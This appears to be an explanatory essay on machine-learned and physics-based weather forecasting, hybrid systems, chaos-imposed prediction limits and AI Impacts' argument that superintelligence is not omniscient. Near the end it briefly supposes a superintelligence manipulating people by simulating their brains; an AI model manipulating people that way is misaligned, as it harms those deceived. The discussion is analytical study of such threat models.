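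ObsCast, a regional system from Microsoft and academic partners, also avoids solver data. In *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) first trained a network to estimate conditions everywhere on a 5 km grid from satellites, radar and weather stations, then trained a second network to forecast these estimates up to 18 hours ahead. For most variables near the ground in the United States, ObsCast had smaller errors than three operational solvers. Its advantage in forecasting rain lasted four to eight hours. When scored against weather stations, its temperature forecasts fell slightly behind the American regional solver's after 14 hours. Its errors also grew along the Canadian border, where weather enters from outside the region.

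Other systems can start a forecast without a solver's analysis but still use reanalysis in training. *HealDA* (2026) presents a network that turns observations into a starting state and is trained to match the ERA5 reanalysis. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) describes training on both raw observations and reanalysis.

| System | Training data | Starting data |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS | Reanalysis and analyses | Analysis |
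| WeatherNext 3 | Reanalysis, analyses and observations | Analysis and satellite images |
| HealDA with a learned forecaster | Reanalysis and observations | Observations |
| GraphDOP | Observations | Observations |
| ObsCast | Observations | Observations |

WeatherNext 3, which Google now runs operationally, shows why developers still want data from a solver. Rasp and colleagues trained part of it on measurements from weather stations, ships and buoys, but its temperature forecasts were then strongly biased in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They removed most of this bias by adding 2,000 imaginary stations per hour, with temperatures taken from ERA5 and ECMWF's forecasts.

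Direct observations have helped WeatherNext 3 most near the ground and in the first hours. At stations left out of its training, its CRPS for temperature was up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's solver ensemble at short ranges. Hourly satellite images allow a new forecast every hour, which gives two to three hours of extra warning for rain. For the upper air several days ahead, WeatherNext 3 can forecast only about six hours further than its predecessor with the same accuracy, and some of that gain may come from its larger network.

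### Solvers contain fitted formulas too

Solvers in turn depend on past data. Specialists still tune the parameterizations of clouds, radiation and rain by hand until the model matches past weather (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023, *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*).

One such number is the entrainment rate, which determines how much surrounding air a storm cloud mixes in as it rises. The equations of motion don't determine it. When Polichtchouk and colleagues doubled the rate in the IFS, clusters of storms became more realistic, but forecasts of the large-scale weather got worse, especially in the tropics. The choice of rate therefore depends partly on which forecasts matter most.

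A solver is partly pattern-based. It calculates the movement of air from physical laws, but its clouds depend on numbers that people chose because they worked in the past. Those numbers might not be the best ones for a much warmer climate, even though the physical laws would still hold.

### What a solver adds

A solver can guarantee conservation by the way it does its sums. Many solvers calculate how much air crosses each boundary between grid cells, subtract it from one cell and add it to the next:

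new mass = old mass + inflow − outflow

A solver that calculates the flow of air between grid cells can keep the total mass constant even if the flow is wrong. A network that predicts each cell separately may not. If it adds 0.01% to the mass of the atmosphere at every six-hour step, the average surface pressure is about 4 hPa too high after ten days, which might be tolerable in a weather forecast. After a year, the atmosphere is 16% too heavy. Some solvers don't conserve mass exactly either. ECMWF's traces air back to where it came from, and needs a small correction to keep the total constant.

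A solver also keeps different variables consistent with one another. Away from the equator and the ground, the Coriolis effect on the wind nearly balances the force from pressure differences. Kochkov and colleagues found that GraphCast represented this balance less and less accurately as its forecasts went on, while ECMWF's solver stayed close to ERA5.

A solver can also run on a finer grid than any existing record of the weather, whereas a network needs examples with that much detail. Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, compared tropical cyclone forecasts from ECMWF's solver ensemble, which has a 9 km grid, and its learned ensemble, which has a 28 km grid. Beyond the first 12 hours, peak winds were about 5 to 8 metres per second too weak in the solver's forecasts and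 12 to 15 too weak in the learned ensemble's. The team expects a 4.4 km grid to improve the solver's winds further. Nobody can predict the position of an individual gust several days ahead, so fine detail at that range is realistic rather than accurate, but it helps forecasters judge how strong a storm could become.

Weather services also need more variables than most networks forecast. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) gives this as one reason it doesn't rely on a network alone.

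### NeuralGCM, a solver with a network inside

NeuralGCM, developed at Google, keeps the equations for the large-scale flow and replaces the fitted formulas with a network. Its forecasts work as follows:

1. An encoder converts the ERA5 starting state to the solver's own levels and applies a learned correction.
2. The solver calculates how fast wind, temperature, surface pressure and moisture are changing because of the large-scale flow.
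3. A neural network estimates the further changes due to clouds, radiation, rain and small eddies. It looks at one column of air at a time and uses the same coefficients for every column.
4. The model adds the two sets of changes, steps forward and repeats the process.
5. A decoder converts the result back to the format of ERA5.

In symbols,

dx/dt = S(x) + NN(x)

where x is the state of the atmosphere, S is the solver's part and NN is the network's. The network is slower to calculate than a solver step, so NeuralGCM updates its part only about every 30 minutes of simulated time and keeps it constant in between.

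Earlier researchers trained such networks separately and then inserted them into a solver. The combination often became unstable, because a small mistake by the network altered the flow, which then differed from the network's training data. Kochkov and colleagues avoided this by training the network while it was connected to the solver. They wrote the solver so that a computer can calculate how the forecast responds to each coefficient, even through hundreds of steps. During training, they lengthened the forecasts from six hours to as much as five days. They adjusted the coefficients to bring the whole forecast closer to ERA5, so the network can also learn to compensate for errors caused by the solver's coarse grid.

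In 732 forecasts for 2020, GraphCast and the most detailed version of NeuralGCM had the smallest errors over the first one to three days. An ensemble version of NeuralGCM with a 140 km grid had a lower CRPS than ECMWF's solver ensemble for almost all variables and ranges up to 15 days. NeuralGCM also kept the balance between wind and pressure better than GraphCast, though not quite as well as ECMWF's solver. When Kochkov and colleagues tested both models on the five years after their training data ended, GraphCast's errors tended to increase with each year, but NeuralGCM's didn't.

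The same model can simulate climate if it is given the observed sea-surface temperatures. In one simulated year it produced 83 tropical cyclones, compared with 86 in ERA5. Over 40 years it followed the observed warming, although much of that trend comes from the sea temperatures it was given. Only 22 of the 37 forty-year runs finished. The others became unstable.

Kochkov and colleagues then made the sea warmer than it has ever been in the data. With 1 or 2 °C of extra warming, NeuralGCM showed some of the changes that climate scientists expect. With 4 °C, its response was wrong and the simulated climate drifted. The equations for the large-scale flow hold at any temperature, so the learned part is the likelier cause. Solving some of the equations evidently doesn't make a model reliable in a new climate. Solving them also didn't restore the fast growth of tiny errors, which begins in the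 small-scale processes that the network handles.

NeuralGCM can also learn from observations through its solver. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) trained a version on satellite measurements of rain as well as ERA5. This version's rainfall was more realistic than ERA5's, including the extremes and the time of day when rain falls. The model was also much more stable, but the researchers still had to train several copies and pick the most stable one.

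### Other ways to give a network physics

Chen and colleagues conclude from their study of energy transfer that learned forecasters need better physical constraints. A developer can add a penalty for breaking a physical law to the loss function:

loss = forecast error + λ × (violation)²

A larger λ makes the network follow the law more closely, though never exactly, and may make its forecasts less accurate. NeuralGCM's training includes a penalty of a similar form, which discourages unrealistic amounts of energy at each scale.

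If a conservation law is built into a network's output, the forecast obeys it exactly. Suppose three neighbouring columns of air, closed to the outside, hold 10, 12 and 8 kg of water per square metre. A network forecasts 11, 12 and 8, which is 1 kg too much in total. Multiplying each value by 30/31 restores the total and gives 10.6, 11.6 and 7.7. This rules out forecasts with an impossible total, but many that obey the law are still wrong. If the true outcome is 9, 11 and 10, the corrected forecast has the water in the wrong places.

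Another approach is to train networks on detailed simulations, which can include conditions that nobody has observed. Researchers have trained climate networks on output from X-SHiELD, a global solver fine enough to represent large storm clouds directly. But according to Kochkov and colleagues, X-SHiELD simulates only 19 days of weather per day of computing on 13,824 processor cores, so a 40-year record like the one used to train most learned forecasters would take over two years to produce.

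Finer simulations are not automatically more accurate either. In the year that Kochkov and colleagues examined, X-SHiELD's average error in the amount of water vapour above each place was 1.74 mm, measured as a depth of liquid water. Using the average of past years gave an error of 1.36 mm, and NeuralGCM's error was 1.09 mm. The comparison slightly favours NeuralGCM because it was trained on ERA5, the same data used as the reference.

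Networks can also imitate a coarser solver to save time. CAMulator, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, learned from simulations by the centre's own atmospheric model. It simulates 480 years per day, about 350 times as fast as the original (Merket, 2026, *Chasing subseasonal forecasts with AI*). That speed allows experiments that would otherwise take too much computing time, but the training simulations provide no independent evidence of where the original model is wrong.

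A further possibility is to recover the equations themselves from data. An algorithm called WSINDy starts with a list of terms that might appear in an equation, such as

∂u/∂t = w₁u + w₂u² + w₃u ∂u/∂x + w₄ ∂²u/∂x² + …

Here u could be the wind, and the algorithm looks for the few nonzero weights w needed to explain the data. A person can read the resulting equation, unlike the millions of coefficients in a network.

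Noise makes this difficult, because rates of change magnify it. If each wind reading has a typical error of 0.1 metres per second, the change between two readings a minute apart has a typical error of 0.14. Expressed per hour, that is 8.5 metres per second, more than the wind normally changes. WSINDy avoids taking differences by multiplying the equation by a smooth function φ that is zero at both ends of a time interval, and then integrating:

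∫ φ (∂u/∂t) dt = −∫ (dφ/dt) u dt

The right side contains the wind but not its rate of change, and the integral averages out much of the noise.

Minor and colleagues used a method called WSINDy to recover known equations from a simulation and from a global set of assimilated weather data, as Eos reports. Data assimilation uses a solver that already contains the laws of the atmosphere, so the second result doesn't show that WSINDy can discover those laws from observations alone. The method also can't yet accurately identify some known equations, including realistic ones for the wind. It may be most useful for finding better formulas for clouds and turbulence, where nobody knows the right equation on the scale of the grid.

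### How weather centres combine the two

The US weather agency NOAA pools forecasts from a solver ensemble and a learned one. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the combined ensemble, with 31 members of each kind, scores higher than either ensemble alone. The learned members use the solver ensemble's starting states. The system went into use in December 2025 (insideHPC, *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, 2025).

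Pooling helps when the two models make different errors. If both are typically wrong by 2 °C, their average is typically wrong by 1.4 °C when their errors are unrelated and by 1.9 °C when the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Little of the gain comes from having twice as many members, since going from 31 to 62 members of one reliable ensemble would reduce the squared error of its mean by less than 2%. Adding the learned model also takes little extra computing, since a 16-day learned forecast uses about 9% of the computing resources of a solver forecast with the same resolution, according to NOAA (2025).

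Canada joins the models while the forecast is running. Its hybrid system, operational since May 2026, uses a network adapted from GraphCast to steer a solver. Meteorologists call the method spectral nudging, and ECMWF's experimental hybrid, which had fewer forecast busts than the IFS, works in the same way. At each time step, the solver's usual calculation gains one extra term:

dX/dt = solver's rate − (X_solver − X_network)/τ

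X stands for a large-scale feature of the temperature or wind, and τ is 12 hours in ECMWF's version. If the solver's temperature is 1.2 °C higher than the network's over a wide region, the extra term lowers it by 0.1 °C per hour. Smaller features still develop according to the solver's own equations and formulas.

In 207 ensemble forecasts from October 2025 to May 2026, nudging extended the range of ECMWF's solver by about half a day outside the tropics and by up to two days within them. Cyclone track forecasts gained 12 to 24 hours between days 3 and 6, and the storms remained as strong as in the ordinary solver. Nudging took about 9% more computing, plus the small amount needed to run the network.

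The hybrid's large-scale forecasts were about as good as those of AIFS alone. AIFS was better for temperature near the ground, while the hybrid was better for near-surface wind and kept the solver's full range of outputs. The main reasons to use the hybrid are therefore the detail it provides and the products that users already depend on.

Separovic, Husain and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling* that nudging brought negligible improvement to Canada's forecasts for the first three days, and fairly little near the ground at any range. Nudging smaller features as well might help, but networks trained to minimise average error produce overly smooth forecasts, and the solver would then pick up that smoothing. At ECMWF, a change to the data assimilation might require retraining the network. The centre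 also needs forecasts for past years for calibration, and these could look better than real-time forecasts because they include years the network trained on.

ECMWF made AIFS operational on 25 February 2025, alongside the IFS, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes a commitment to both kinds of model. Boucher and colleagues also want a fully learned system that works directly from observations, alongside the one that begins with data assimilation. A prototype of GraphDOP already runs daily and delivers a forecast ten minutes after the last observations arrive. Before forecasters could rely on it, it would have to handle satellite failures and new satellites that were not in its training data.

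## Would a far more capable AI escape the limit?

A far more capable AI could build better forecasting models, extract more information from existing observations and choose more useful things to measure. But it could not recover details of the starting state that left no trace in any measurement.

Suppose two starting states fit all the observations equally well, and one leads to a storm over London in ten days while the other doesn't. If neither state is more plausible to begin with, the best possible forecast is a 50% chance of a storm, and further thought alone can't improve it. A clever forecaster might notice that the two states differ mainly in the humidity over one part of the Atlantic, and send an aircraft to measure it. The measurement could then show which state is correct.

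An AI could gain roughly the difference between the practical and the intrinsic limit. Craig and Selz put this difference at about six days, from seven to 13, and most of the gain would have to come from better starting data. Some of it might need no new instruments, because forecasters probably don't yet extract everything from existing observations. If the intrinsic limit is two to three weeks, as Judt estimates, an AI could gain more. An AI might also discover that these estimates are wrong, but that would correct our knowledge of the limit without changing the limit itself.

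### A ceiling for every forecaster

The same reasoning applies to other chaotic systems. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits how accurate some predictions can be, however intelligent the forecaster. Their essay introduces a series on chaos by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They define a superintelligence as a system with unlimited thinking ability and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They contrast it with an intellect that Laplace imagined in 1814, which would know every force and the position of every object and be uncertain of nothing.

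Heninger and Johnson start from the fact that some uncertainty always remains. Instruments have finite precision, calculations contain rounding errors, and heat and quantum effects add randomness at small scales. Chaos enlarges this uncertainty until it is as big as the quantity being predicted. After that, even a superintelligence can't reliably predict the exact state. It can often still predict statistics, such as how frequently each kind of state occurs, although in some systems these also change unpredictably. They conclude that intelligence brings diminishing returns in chaotic systems, because plans depend on predictions.

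The weather supports the part of Heninger and Johnson's argument about prediction more strongly than they suggest. They expect logarithmic returns from better starting data, so each tenfold cut in the error would add the same number of days to the forecast. But in Craig and Selz's experiments, only the first such cut helps much. Heninger and Johnson's limit of about 10 days for the weather, however, is close to today's practical limit, which better forecasting can still extend.

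### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates such a limit for a simplified pinball table. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps L of 5 cm between them. The table is flat and frictionless, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

If the ball's path is off-centre by a distance b, the ball strikes the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ. A small error db in the path therefore changes the angle by dθ = db/(R cos θ). The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so its new direction is wrong by 2dθ. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, the error has grown to at least

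2L dθ = 2L db/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db = 5 db

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. The table shows the error for a ball launched to within 0.1 mm and for one launched to within the width of an atom.

| Bounces | Error, 0.1 mm launch | Error, atom-width launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 mm | 0.0000001 mm |
| 3 | 12.5 mm | 0.00001 mm |
| 4 | 62.5 mm | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | Unpredictable | 0.04 mm |
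| 11 | Unpredictable | 4.9 mm |
| 12 | Unpredictable | 24 mm |

A ball aimed at the centre of a disk may miss it once the error exceeds the disk's radius of 20 mm. Launching the ball a million times more accurately raises the number of predictable bounces only from 3 to 11.

Heninger argues that nobody could fix the ball's position more exactly than the width of an atom, because of the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics. Under this principle, the more exactly a position is fixed, the less certain the speed becomes. For an 80-gram ball, however, the principle alone would allow a position roughly ten million times more exact. The bumps and vibrations of the atoms on the ball and disks are a more likely obstacle. The limit on how many bounces can be predicted changes little either way, since even a ball placed as exactly as quantum mechanics allows would become unpredictable after about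 22 bounces.

### Playing well without a long forecast

Heninger also says that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Pinball is a counterexample, because some people are much better at it than others. Heninger acknowledges that professionals catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to the flippers. They mostly avoid the parts of the table where the motion is chaotic.

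Catching the ball also removes the accumulated error. A player who launches the ball accurately to within 0.1 mm and catches it after two bounces faces an error of about 2.5 mm each time, however long the game lasts. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) likewise accepts that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic areas. The 12-bounce limit applies to forecasts of an undisturbed ball and does not cap the score.

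Many plans also work without a forecast of the exact outcome. In *superintelligence is not omniscience*, a discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that people deal with the weather partly by preparing for whatever comes. Suppose a wedding is a month away, the chance of rain is 30%, and rain would cause €10,000 of damage. Hiring a marquee for €2,000 is worthwhile, because the expected damage without one is €3,000. A perfect forecast would save another €1,400 on average, since the couple would hire the marquee only 30% of the time. A planner who finds a cheaper precaution gains less from a forecast. If the couple can find a hall that costs just €200 more than the garden, a perfect forecast would save them only €140 on average.

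Another commenter points out that the essay conflates two claims, since a superintelligence can be far from omniscient and still far more capable than people. AI Impacts largely agrees. It discusses Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's argument that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails and people rely on rules of thumb. On this argument, people assisted by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts considers this conclusion unlikely, because people are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable.

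### Steering instead of forecasting

A capable AI could also act on a chaotic system instead of only watching it. The mathematician John von Neumann suggested this for the weather in a talk at Princeton around 1950. Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* notes that the physicist Freeman Dyson summarized the idea as predicting all stable processes and controlling all unstable ones, words often misattributed to von Neumann. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, von Neumann expected people to intervene in the weather and climate within a few decades, and perhaps to weaken hurricanes. He thought the main difficulty would be predicting the effects in detail.

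A chaotic system repeatedly passes close to steady or repeating states that it can't maintain by itself. When it comes close to one, a small push in the right direction can hold it there, and further pushes correct any remaining error. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) describes how Ott, Grebogi and Yorke used this method in 1990 to overcome Dyson's 1985 objection that a small push only moves a chaotic system from one chaotic motion to another.

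The logistic map shows how this works. Let each number x be followed by px(1 − x), with p = 3.9. If x is about 0.7436, it stays the same forever, but any small error nearly doubles at each step. To cancel the error, the controller changes p for one step by

change in p = −(U/V) × error

U, the factor by which the error grows, is −1.9, and V, which measures how strongly the next number depends on p, is about 0.19. If x is too high by 0.001, raising p from 3.9 to 3.91 leaves an error of less than 0.00001, compared with 0.0019 if p is left alone. The controller needs to predict only one step ahead, but it has to keep measuring x.

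Sensitive dependence can even reduce the effort needed to control a system. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) describes how small pushes can keep the solution of Lorenz's three equations on one wing of its attractor. Planning further ahead made the necessary pushes smaller, because the system amplified them.

Storms are much harder to control. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) tried to weaken a simulated tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, their controller estimated the storm's state from imperfect observations and ran 100 one-hour forecasts to choose where to remove water vapour from the air just above the sea, typically about 250 km from the storm's centre. The storm weakened in five of six versions of the experiment, all but the one that allowed the fewest changes.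 Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 km², compared with about 100,000 km² in an earlier study of artificial ocean cooling.

Even so, removing that much vapour would require cutting evaporation by a quarter to a half, in places that changed from hour to hour. The controller also had an unusually dense set of observations and used the same model that had produced the storm. Sawada and colleagues do not claim that anyone could do this to a real cyclone. American researchers seeded real cyclones with silver iodide between 1962 and 1981 but could not confirm a robust effect.

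Controlling the weather still requires prediction, but it replaces one long forecast with many short ones. A butterfly might affect whether a tornado forms next month, but nobody could choose a wing flap to prevent the tornado, because nobody can calculate the flap's effect that far ahead. AI Impacts similarly argues that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust the intervention daily as new uncertainties grew.

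Making the whole atmosphere follow a chosen course is probably out of reach. *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (2026) compares this task with data assimilation, which keeps a simulated atmosphere close to the real one by substantially changing the simulated variables. This only requires overwriting numbers in a computer, whereas controlling the real atmosphere in the same way would require changing the air around the world. The paper adds that weather-control researchers have more limited aims.

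Flaws in a learned forecaster could also mislead an AI that used it to plan interventions. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) searched for small changes to the atmosphere that would reduce extreme rain. One method found physically implausible changes that reduced the forecast rain only by exploiting quirks of the network. The paper proposes a method that produces more plausible changes, but a reduction in forecast rain is still weak evidence that less rain would fall.

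### Beyond the weather

Whether other systems have a similar limit depends on how fast errors grow and on what one wants to predict. AI Impacts gives two extreme examples. Convection in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but a small error there would probably take at least 100,000 years to grow by a factor of e, so chaos hardly limits forecasts over a human lifetime. In chaotic networks of neurons, an error typically grows that much in less than a second.

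AI Impacts infers that even the most accurate possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original wherever the brain's activity is chaotic. If so, a superintelligence couldn't manipulate people by simulating their brains and testing what to say to them. But neurons behave chaotically only under some conditions, and nobody knows how much this chaos affects the brain as a whole. Manipulation doesn't require a simulation either, since swindlers succeed without one.

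Much behaviour is predictable even if the exact state of the brain is not. Most adults asked for 7 × 8 will answer 56, regardless of small differences in their neurons. AI Impacts accepts that some behaviour is predictable and that other behaviour may have predictable statistics.

A language model learns from past writing how likely each word is to come next. It can do this well without being able to predict exactly what a particular person will write tomorrow, just as a forecaster can know a town's climate without knowing its weather a month ahead. Chaos in the writer's brain doesn't by itself show how well a model could predict that person's words. To establish a limit, researchers would have to show that small, unmeasurable differences in the brain change what the person writes, and how quickly.

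Patterns can also fail for reasons that have little to do with chaos. In financial markets, traders who discover a pattern act on it, and their trades can make it disappear. AI Impacts therefore suggests that traders' reactions to predictions are a better way to think about markets than chaos is.
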